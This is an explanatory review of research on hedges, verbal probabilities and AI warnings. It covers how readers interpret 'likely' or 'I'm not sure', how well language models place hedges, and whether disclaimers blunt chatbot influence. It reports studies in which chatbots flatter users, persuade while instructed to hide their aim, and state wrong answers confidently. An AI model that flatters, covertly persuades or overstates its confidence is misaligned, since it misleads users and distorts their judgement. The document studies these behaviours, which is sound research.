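A reader who takes a hedge seriously still has to decide how much doubt it expresses. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies in which people translated phrases expressing probability into percentages. Across 35 phrases, the average translation ran from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with the rest spread fairly evenly between them. But translations often varied between studies and between people in the same study. Vogel and colleagues cite one study in which readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

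*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of laypeople reading about health. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest individual answers from four studies that reported them. A dash means that those studies reported none for that phrase.

| Phrase | Average reading | Lowest and highest study averages | Individual answers |
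|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | – |
| Common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 10% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | – |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |

Vogel and colleagues describe research suggesting that each person uses words like "likely" and "possible" fairly consistently, but that the probabilities attached to them vary from person to person. Two people might both rank "likely" above "possible", but one might put "likely" at 60% and the other at 85%.

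People also interpret probability words partly by what they already expect, so "a chance of rain" suggests a higher probability in Scotland than in the Sahara. Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which polite speakers chose words that conveyed lower risks. A patient who hears that a complication is "possible" may therefore wonder whether the doctor is understating the risk to be kind.

Official definitions of probability words differ, and readers don't reliably follow them. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. In European guidelines for medicine leaflets, "rare" side effects are those that affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, but laypeople in the health review read the word as 10% on average, at least a hundred times too high. Giving people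 a conversion table helps only slightly, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. With extreme phrases, readers also tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

The same difficulty affects attempts to make AI hedge accurately. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used Vogel and colleagues' averages to train models to write "likely" when their confidence is between 55% and 70%. Readers in the health studies would take "likely" to mean 72% on average, and many would take it to mean much more.

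These differences also mean that a hedged claim can raise belief. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 40% chance that magnesium does little for cramps, and Tom thinks there is a 90% chance. Both read that it "probably" does little, take this to mean 70% and adopt that figure. Priya becomes more convinced and Tom less so. Experiments usually compare a hedged claim with the same claim stated plainly, so a finding that a hedge lowered belief means that readers believed the claim less than they would have without the hedge. They may still believe it more than they did before reading it.

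### Why the results conflict

The effect of a hedge depends partly on who makes it. A witness who is unsure what she saw gives jurors a reason to doubt her eyesight or memory. A scientist who admits that her sample was small shows that she understands her study and is willing to weaken her main claim. A writer who concedes a point to opponents might seem honest for the same reason, though that may not change readers' opinions. It's unclear whether chatbots benefit in this way. Readers may not think a chatbot has anything to lose by admitting doubt, and experiments with AI have found different effects for first-person and impersonal hedges.

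What a hedge is about also matters. In the earlier review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguished direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. "Unemployment could be somewhat higher" is direct, while "the survey missed many young people" is indirect. Jensen's scientists mostly expressed the indirect kind, which gives readers some idea of what went wrong and how it might be fixed. The most damaging sentence in the 2020 experiments was direct and gave no explanation.

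Readers can admire a scientist for admitting a limitation and still lose patience with a field whose experts disagree. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which conflicting messages about red meat and cancer reduced trust in scientists, especially when researchers or findings contradicted each other.

What the studies measured probably explains most of the remaining differences in their results. Studies that asked about the source found small gains, small losses or no change. Studies that asked about the claim itself more often found that hedging lowered trust in a number, the credibility of a conclusion or the proportion of students who accepted a false story. This is roughly what a good hedge should do, since readers should be able to doubt a claim without thinking less of the person who admitted it was uncertain.

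But the pattern comes mostly from comparing studies that also differ in their topics and readers, and Wang found no significant effect on beliefs or trust. Van der Bles and colleagues provide the best direct evidence because they asked the same people about the number and its source. However, they varied how they described the uncertainty around a figure, not whether the figure was accurate, so they could not test whether readers doubted the right claims. A writer who hedged true and false claims equally often could have produced the same fall in trust.

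## Do hedges in AI answers help readers reject wrong ones?

Hedges can help readers reject wrong AI answers, but mainly when they appear in the wrong answers. AI models often leave those answers unhedged.

### Random hedges on medical answers

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

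One group saw these answers without hedges. A second group saw half of them with a first-person hedge at the start, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and a third saw half with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

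People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time and were right 63.9% of the time. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%, both statistically significant changes. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, neither significantly different from the group without hedges. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, though the AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

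Kim and colleagues then looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The table shows the share of people who gave the AI's answer, calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

| Group and type of answer | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Difference |
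|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |
| No AI (same answer by coincidence) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

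Even with a first-person hedge in front of them, about half of the participants gave the AI's wrong answer.

### Less trust or better judgement?

A hedge can make people reject more wrong answers just by making them reject more answers overall. To help separate this effect from better judgement, the last column of the table shows discrimination, which is how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones. If a hedge lowers acceptance of both by the same amount, discrimination doesn't change.

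In the impersonal group, hedging reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 12. Most of that drop is a general fall in trust. In the first-person group, hedging reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of right answers by 3. Readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved in both groups, but only by about 4 points in the impersonal group and 5 in the first-person group.

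The improvement in accuracy is a little surprising, because the hedges were placed at random. The most likely explanation is that hedges led some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing an internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, they spent 2.23 minutes on each hedged question and 1.84 minutes on each of the others. Someone who looks up a hedged answer may find that it is right and keep it.

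The first-person hedges also seem to have made readers more doubtful of answers without a hedge. The group that saw these hedges accepted 56.4% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67.0% in the group that saw no hedges at all. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect, in which marking some claims makes the unmarked ones more believable. The group that saw hedges was also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25), but its ratings of the system's competence and honesty hardly differed.

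"I'm not sure" may have a larger effect than "It's not clear" because it leads more readers to doubt the AI itself. When participants explained why the system had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Readers who doubt the AI may have more reason to look elsewhere than readers who think the question is hard, since a hard question would be hard for any source.

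### How much doubt readers hear in a phrase

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested many more phrases on far fewer people. They asked 25 participants to imagine a trivia game with an AI. Each participant saw a question about the capital of an obscure country and only the first few words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's". The participant then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

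| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm confident it's" | 92% |

People relied on clearly hedged answers about 10% of the time and on confident ones about 89% of the time. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because with 25 people, each person's choice is worth four percentage points. For example, "very likely" scored below "likely", and "I'm not confident, maybe it's" scored 20% while "I am not confident, maybe it's" scored zero.

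Plain statements, such as "It's" followed by the answer, scored 86%, almost as high as the confident phrases. Readers apparently take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so giving a wrong answer without a hedge has much the same effect as stating it confidently.

OpenAI recommends "I think" for uncertain guesses, but readers were split almost evenly on whether to rely on answers that used it. "I'm not sure" would be a better way to get readers to check an answer.

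These figures probably overstate the effect of hedges in ordinary use. Participants had only the phrase to judge, and they could say they would look an answer up without doing so. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw a full answer with sources. Those in the first-person group agreed with 73.4% of hedged answers and 79.5% of unhedged ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

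Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn how reliable Marvin's phrases are. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds, saw full answers and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and sounded sure only about right ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds and then became reliable. Participants scored 76% in those rounds and 86% afterwards. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on, participants scored 66% at first and 98% later. Confident mistakes therefore hurt later scores more than needless hedges did. But Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out people who weren't trying, so the scores are probably higher than ordinary users would achieve.

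### What the model knows and what the reader infers

A language model often contains some information about whether its answer is right. One way to extract it is to compare the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer with the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of 301 participants, who read answers and explanations from OpenAI and Google models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

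The researchers compared the two using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and they generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the multiple-choice questions.

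So the models' ordinary explanations left out information the models had about their own errors. When the researchers had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", readers' confidence rose with each step for all three models and both types of question.

People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. For one of the models, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had nine. The longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. If a developer adds a hedge to an answer and then several sentences defending the answer, the extra length may raise the confidence that the hedge was meant to lower.

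Steyvers and colleagues then used the existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where the phrase a participant had seen happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, without much knowledge of the subject, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Readers who correctly doubt an answer still need a way to find a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

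### Hedges on the wrong moves

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle to directly compare well-placed hedges with badly placed ones in full AI messages, which none of the studies above did. A person sees a pattern made of four pieces and describes a piece to an AI. The AI can't see the pattern, and it chooses a piece from a set of 24 and places it. If the person asks for "the pink spiral" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one, and the person won't notice because they can't see the board.

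The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded games in which the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Only about 36% of the AI's moves were right. After each move, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. They also rated how confident the AI sounded. Each person saw one of five versions, all with the same moves, and about 42 people saw each version.

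| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points | 85.5 |
| Plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points | 85.7 |
| Plus the description and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points | 58.5 |
| Plus the description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points | 56.6 |
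| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points | 83.3 |

GPT-4.1's original messages often just repeated the person's own ambiguous words. Participants accepted wrong moves as often as right ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

The second version added a sentence precisely describing the piece the AI had actually placed. Someone who had asked for a clockwise spiral could now see that the AI had placed a counter-clockwise one. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by a statistically significant 21 points, while acceptance of right moves stayed the same. The AI expressed no doubt and sounded as confident as before, but people caught errors because the description gave them something to check.

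The researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points compared with the description alone, which was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves fell by 5 points, which was not significant.

Acceptance of the moves that carried a hedge fell from 59% to 34% (*p* = 0.014). The evidence that discrimination improved is weaker. That improvement was significant when the researchers corrected for the several comparisons they made on that outcome, but not when they corrected for all their main comparisons together.

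Descriptions and hedges therefore each account for about half of the fall from 78% to 36%. Adding hedges to GPT-4.1's original vague messages might not produce the same result, because a person who doubts a vague message has nothing to compare with the instruction.

**Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty.** No real system can use the third version, since it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. The fourth version used information a developer could get. In a separate request, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces, and they added a hedge when those probabilities were widely spread. They set the threshold to flag about as many moves as GPT-4.1 got wrong across all its recorded games.

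These hedges made the AI sound just as unsure as the perfectly placed ones, but discrimination was significantly lower, by 27 points. Participants also accepted wrong moves at a rate 14 points higher, though this difference was significant only under the less strict correction. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedging was barely better than random placement.

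Acceptance was lower with these hedges than with the description alone, falling from 79% to 60% for right moves and from 57% to 50% for wrong moves. For right moves that carried a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges like these can do more harm than good. The averages are consistent with this, but none of the differences in decisions between the two versions was statistically significant.

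People who could see the board did about as well as those who had descriptions and perfectly placed hedges, with no significant difference on any measure of their decisions. The AI still sounded confident to those who could see the board, which suggests that people will overrule a confident AI if they can see its mistake.

Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the game. In a live game, someone who wrongly rejected a move would lose time correcting it and might start to ignore the hedges. The AI was also wrong on nearly two-thirds of its moves. A chatbot that is usually right would give many more needless hedges if it hedged right answers at the same rate.

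### How well do models place their hedges?

In Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), *Wrong with Confidence*, five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answered 142 factual questions. Each question had a clear version and a version with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers counted only hedges that the models wrote without being asked. Working back from the published percentages gives these approximate counts for the questions that the models tried to answer:

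| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The columns show that the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The rows show that hedged answers were more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still be misled by two in five of them. The AUC for hedging as a sign of error was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

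A little algebra shows what this could do for readers. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and *r* the share of right answers that do. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of any answer by *d* percentage points. Then:

- acceptance of wrong answers falls by *w* × *d*
- acceptance of right answers falls by *r* × *d*
- discrimination improves by (*w* − *r*) × *d*

If *d* is 25 points, as it was for hedged wrong moves in the puzzle, the five models' hedges would improve discrimination by about 3 points. Hedging half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would improve it by 12.5 points. Random hedges would not improve it, because *w* and *r* would be equal. Stronger wording increases *d*, but if *w* and *r* are nearly equal, it mostly makes people reject more answers, both right and wrong. These estimates are rough because, when people check answers, a hedge may affect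 how often they reject right and wrong ones by different amounts.

The 75.3% of wrong answers counted as having no hedge include some with mild hedges, because Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge varied from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, and the study included no proprietary models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

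The models had an obvious reason to hedge on the incomplete questions. They asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of the guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the clear questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, only slightly more than the 22.3% for clear ones, and the difference was not significant. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

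Poelitz and colleagues found something similar in proprietary models. They replayed the recorded puzzle instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). When the models saw the pieces as images, they asked for clarification on 3.5%, 16.7% and 6.2% of turns respectively. They rarely gave a general hedge instead of placing a piece (less than 1% of the time). Only GPT-5 asked significantly more often when a question would have helped, and only with images. With text descriptions of the pieces, it asked about as often whether or not a question would have helped.

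A developer could try to add the missing hedges automatically. If the three models had hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median, they would have hedged 57% to 68% of their wrong moves and 41% to 48% of their right ones. In the formula above, *w* − *r* would be between 11 and 27 percentage points.

The models' uncertainty reflected some kinds of difficulty better than others. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, errors and uncertainty both rose. When they added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose sharply but uncertainty barely changed. The models usually chose a single look-alike and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right piece. Hedges based on a model's uncertainty will miss mistakes like these.

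Training may partly explain the shortage of hedges. Some reward models score unhedged answers higher than hedged ones, even when the unhedged answers are wrong. Human raters also favor unhedged answers, but less strongly. In datasets of human ratings used to train models, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, a small but statistically significant difference.

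### Training models to hedge accurately

Researchers have tried to make a model's wording match its confidence by training it to hedge. Eikema and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and measured how often its answers contradicted one another. They labelled an answer "certain" if nearly all of the answers agreed and "possible" if about half did. They then trained the model on these labelled answers so that it would add the right phrase by itself.

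One open model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 0.52 before training, on a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means they match it perfectly. Asking the model to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and training raised it to 0.78. The model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the test.

But a model can repeat the same misconception ten times out of ten, and this method then trains it to call the misconception "certain". The wording can also be odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This matches the model's low confidence, but a reader would learn little more from it than from "I don't know".

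Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite a model's finished answers. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, then adjusts that estimate using earlier answers known to be right or wrong. It looks up hedges that sound about as confident as the adjusted estimate, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. Because the adjustment uses the model's record of errors, it can correct a model that generally sounds too confident. Across five open models, the mismatch between how confident answers sounded and how often they were right fell by up to 58%.

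A model's average confidence can match its accuracy without helping readers decide which answers to check. This would happen if a model were right 53% of the time and gave 53% confidence for every answer. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to this in the puzzle. Across all its recorded moves, it gave the pieces it placed an average probability of 55% and was right 53% of the time. But on the games used in the reader experiment, its AUC was 0.5, meaning its confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones.

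Models also use the same phrase differently from one task to another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They first measured GPT-5's average confidence when it used a given phrase. That average was off by 11 percentage points on similar questions and by 26 points on a different kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 8 and 12 points. A user who had learned how much confidence "likely" signals in GPT-5's trivia answers could misread the same word in a medical answer.

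For several models, the clearest signal was whether there was a hedge at all. Qwen3-32B's phrases kept nearly the same order of confidence from task to task, with a correlation of 0.88, but this fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. That model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" may therefore not reflect a difference in confidence that readers can use.

These projects mostly use other AI models to score hedges. Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge how certain each answer sounded, and its judgements closely matched the researchers' own labels for 100 answers. Yeh and colleagues also used language models to estimate how confident each phrase would sound to a reader. Such scores can show whether a hedge fits the answering model's confidence or accuracy, but not whether readers will reject a wrong answer or keep a right one.

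The reader experiments suggest that whether hedges help depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its mistakes. When Steyvers and colleagues matched wording to internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but those models' confidence already predicted correctness with an AUC of about 0.75 or higher. The hedges on the puzzles were based on a signal no better than chance, and they had no detectable benefit for readers. Training a model to report its confidence faithfully should therefore help most on questions where that confidence already predicts its errors well.

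## Do disclaimers and warnings change beliefs or only opinions of the system?

A disclaimer or warning, unlike a hedge, usually covers a whole conversation, so readers have to work out which parts to distrust. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether such notices change beliefs. In one, a banner about flattery changed what people thought of a chatbot but had no reliable effect on how they judged their own behaviour. In the other, a warning about persuasion roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political attitudes.

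### A warning about flattery and a warning about persuasion

Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to offset an already measured influence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair their conflicts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a single conversation reduced willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict by up to 28%. Telling people that the response came from an AI made no difference.

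The two sycophancy banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered several ratings of the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The shorter banner, which left out the statement about harm to relationships, changed people's belief that they were in the right by −0.08 (95% interval −0.19 to +0.03) and their willingness to repair the conflict by +0.06 (95% interval −0.05 to +0.17). Neither change was statistically significant, but both intervals include a small benefit.

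*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Every participant talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. Beforehand, some read a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue.

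In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some of them read an extra line giving the side the chatbot would argue for. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, but for people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose its side at random.

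| Warning and topic | Effect on attitudes, in points out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, housing | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| General warning, 15 political questions | −3.23 | −6.51 to +0.04 |
| General warning plus direction, 15 political questions | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |
| All results pooled | −2.06 | −3.40 to −0.73 |

A negative number means that people who saw the warning moved less towards the chatbot's side. Orchinik and Rand also report the pooled result as a 48.1% reduction in attitude change (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). But 2.06 is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average.

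The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand pooled them separately. To get the percentage, they divided the warning's effect in each of 32 comparisons by the attitude change in the matching control group, then averaged the results. Attitudes in the control groups changed by very different amounts on different topics, so an average of percentages need not match an average of points.

The percentage may also be too high. If a control group moves a lot by chance, the percentage reduction comes out larger and looks more precise, and pooling gives more weight to estimates that look more precise. The finding that the warning reduced persuasion is therefore more certain than the claim that it cut persuasion in half.

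### Are the two results really different?

The two effects are nearly the same size on a common scale, although Orchinik and Rand report a large percentage reduction and Ibrahim and colleagues report no reliable reduction. Orchinik and Rand don't give a standardised effect, but a similar experiment with a 100-point attitude scale had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With that standard deviation, their reduction of 2.06 points would be a *d* of about −0.08. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated effects of −0.08 and −0.09 on people's belief that they were in the right.

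Part of the difference is statistical power. Orchinik and Rand asked people for their views before and after the conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards whether people thought they were in the right. Some people arrive convinced that they behaved well and others arrive feeling guilty, and this variation can hide a small effect. Measuring it beforehand lets researchers remove much of it:

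new interval width = old interval width × √(1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in final answers that the starting answers explain. If *R*² were 45%, the confidence interval for two groups of 650 would shrink from about ±0.11 to ±0.08, and an effect of −0.09 would be just significant. So Ibrahim and colleagues might have reported a small benefit if they had also asked the same question at the start.

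But low statistical power doesn't explain every null result, because the experiment was already precise enough to rule out a worthwhile effect of the longer banner on willingness to repair the conflict.

It is also unclear how much influence the banners could have removed. Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show what people would have thought without flattery. If the flattery had raised people's belief that they were in the right by 0.2 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.09 would remove nearly half of that effect, but only 15% of it if the flattery had raised the belief by 0.6.

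The trust results are hard to compare because the two experiments asked about different things. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used. Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general, and trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from −2.35 to +0.69. Someone can become suspicious of one chatbot without losing trust in the technology, so the experiments don't show that one warning changes opinions of the system and the other changes beliefs.

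Self-reported attitudes may also understate how much people changed their minds, because those who have just read that a chatbot may try to manipulate them might not want to admit, even to themselves, that it succeeded. The housing experiment asked participants which charity should receive $100, which gave them a little more reason to answer sincerely, but Orchinik and Rand averaged that choice with four ordinary attitude questions.

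### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

The 27-point standard deviation comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two notices directly. They assigned each of 1,500 UK adults to discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. They told participants that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, running on GPT-5.6-terra, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

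One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the chat saying that they would be talking to an AI, and a banner repeating this throughout. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its aim. This group's banner said that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion.

| Notice | Average move towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
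|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had practically no effect. After adjusting for starting attitudes and topic, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated a difference of 0.06 points from the group without a notice and could rule out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (*d* = 0.25), about three times the pooled effect that Orchinik and Rand found.

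People who saw the intent disclosure also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They reported mentally arguing against it more, but they were not significantly angrier. The disclosure therefore changed both their opinion of the chatbot and their attitude toward the issue.

The disclosure didn't work by making people leave early. After the two compulsory rounds, people who saw it wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0). In a real campaign, many people might close the window as soon as they read the disclosure, which would reduce the chatbot's influence further.

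Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy together, so their experiment can't show which of these mattered. Orchinik and Rand tested the aim by adding it to a general warning that mentioned persuasion only as something models can do. The addition made no significant difference, but each estimate had a margin of error of more than three points, so a moderate extra benefit remains possible.

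A smaller change in attitude isn't always an improvement, since the UK chatbot used evidence and some of its arguments may have been good. Neither experiment tested whether people resisted false or misleading claims more than true ones, so neither can show that the warnings improved readers' judgement.

### Why warnings about flattery may do less

The topic may explain the remaining difference, since people may hold their views on zoning less firmly than those on a quarrel with a sister. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. If that result holds up, warnings about flattery do little even when the subject is politics.

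A better explanation may be that a warning is easier to follow when readers don't have to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against what people already believed, so they could resist it by keeping their own opinion. To resist a flattering chatbot, users have to give up a conclusion they probably already held. The words "may agree with and validate you" also describe something many people would like.

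Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results count slightly against this account. Their chatbot also talked to people who already supported the policy, and the disclosure did not provoke significantly more anger or counterarguing among opponents than among supporters. But this comparison tested emotional and mental resistance, not how much people's attitudes changed.

The warnings also differ in whether they mention an intention. Psychologists have long argued that people resist influence when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, and both successful warnings were about persuasion. The sycophancy banners described a tendency to agree but did not suggest that anyone wanted something from the user. AI labels do not mention motives either, which is consistent with their lack of effect.

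Timing is less likely to be the main reason. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning before the chat, and Ibrahim and colleagues showed theirs during it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed each of their notices both before and during the chat, and the AI label still failed, so a prominent notice can fail at either time. Showing a sycophancy warning earlier might still help, but no group in these experiments saw one before the chat.

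People may also learn to recognise a manipulation tactic without getting better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 7,286 participants, that taught people in advance about emotional manipulation. Participants became better at spotting it but not at telling true from false, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed texts, so the findings may not apply to conversations.

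Even a perfectly rational reader might not be able to correct for a chatbot's flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs correctly but can become increasingly sure of something false. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic ended up badly mistaken much less often than users who didn't. But they still generally did worse than informed users whose chatbot made errors unrelated to their opinions.

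The informed users did not know how sycophantic their chatbot was, so they couldn't tell how much of its agreement to discount. Someone who reads a banner saying that a chatbot "may agree" has the same problem. If the chatbot says she was right to shout at her sister, she can't tell whether she was right or it was just flattering her.

### Notices that only identify an AI or advise checking

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Gallegos and others in which a plain AI label also did not make written policy messages less persuasive. They cite another, by Boissin and others, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human.

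Most chatbot users probably learn nothing from the label. In the UK experiment, 98% to 99% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, including the group that saw no notice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This rule can protect people from persuasion only if they don't already know, and if knowing makes them more careful. Neither was true in this experiment, though a label could matter more in a social media feed, where readers may not know who wrote a post.

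Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, for some targeted advertisements, explain how they chose their audience. A similar rule for chatbots would require a campaign to disclose the instructions it gave the chatbot. Campaigns might not describe their instructions honestly, so someone would have to check the disclosures.

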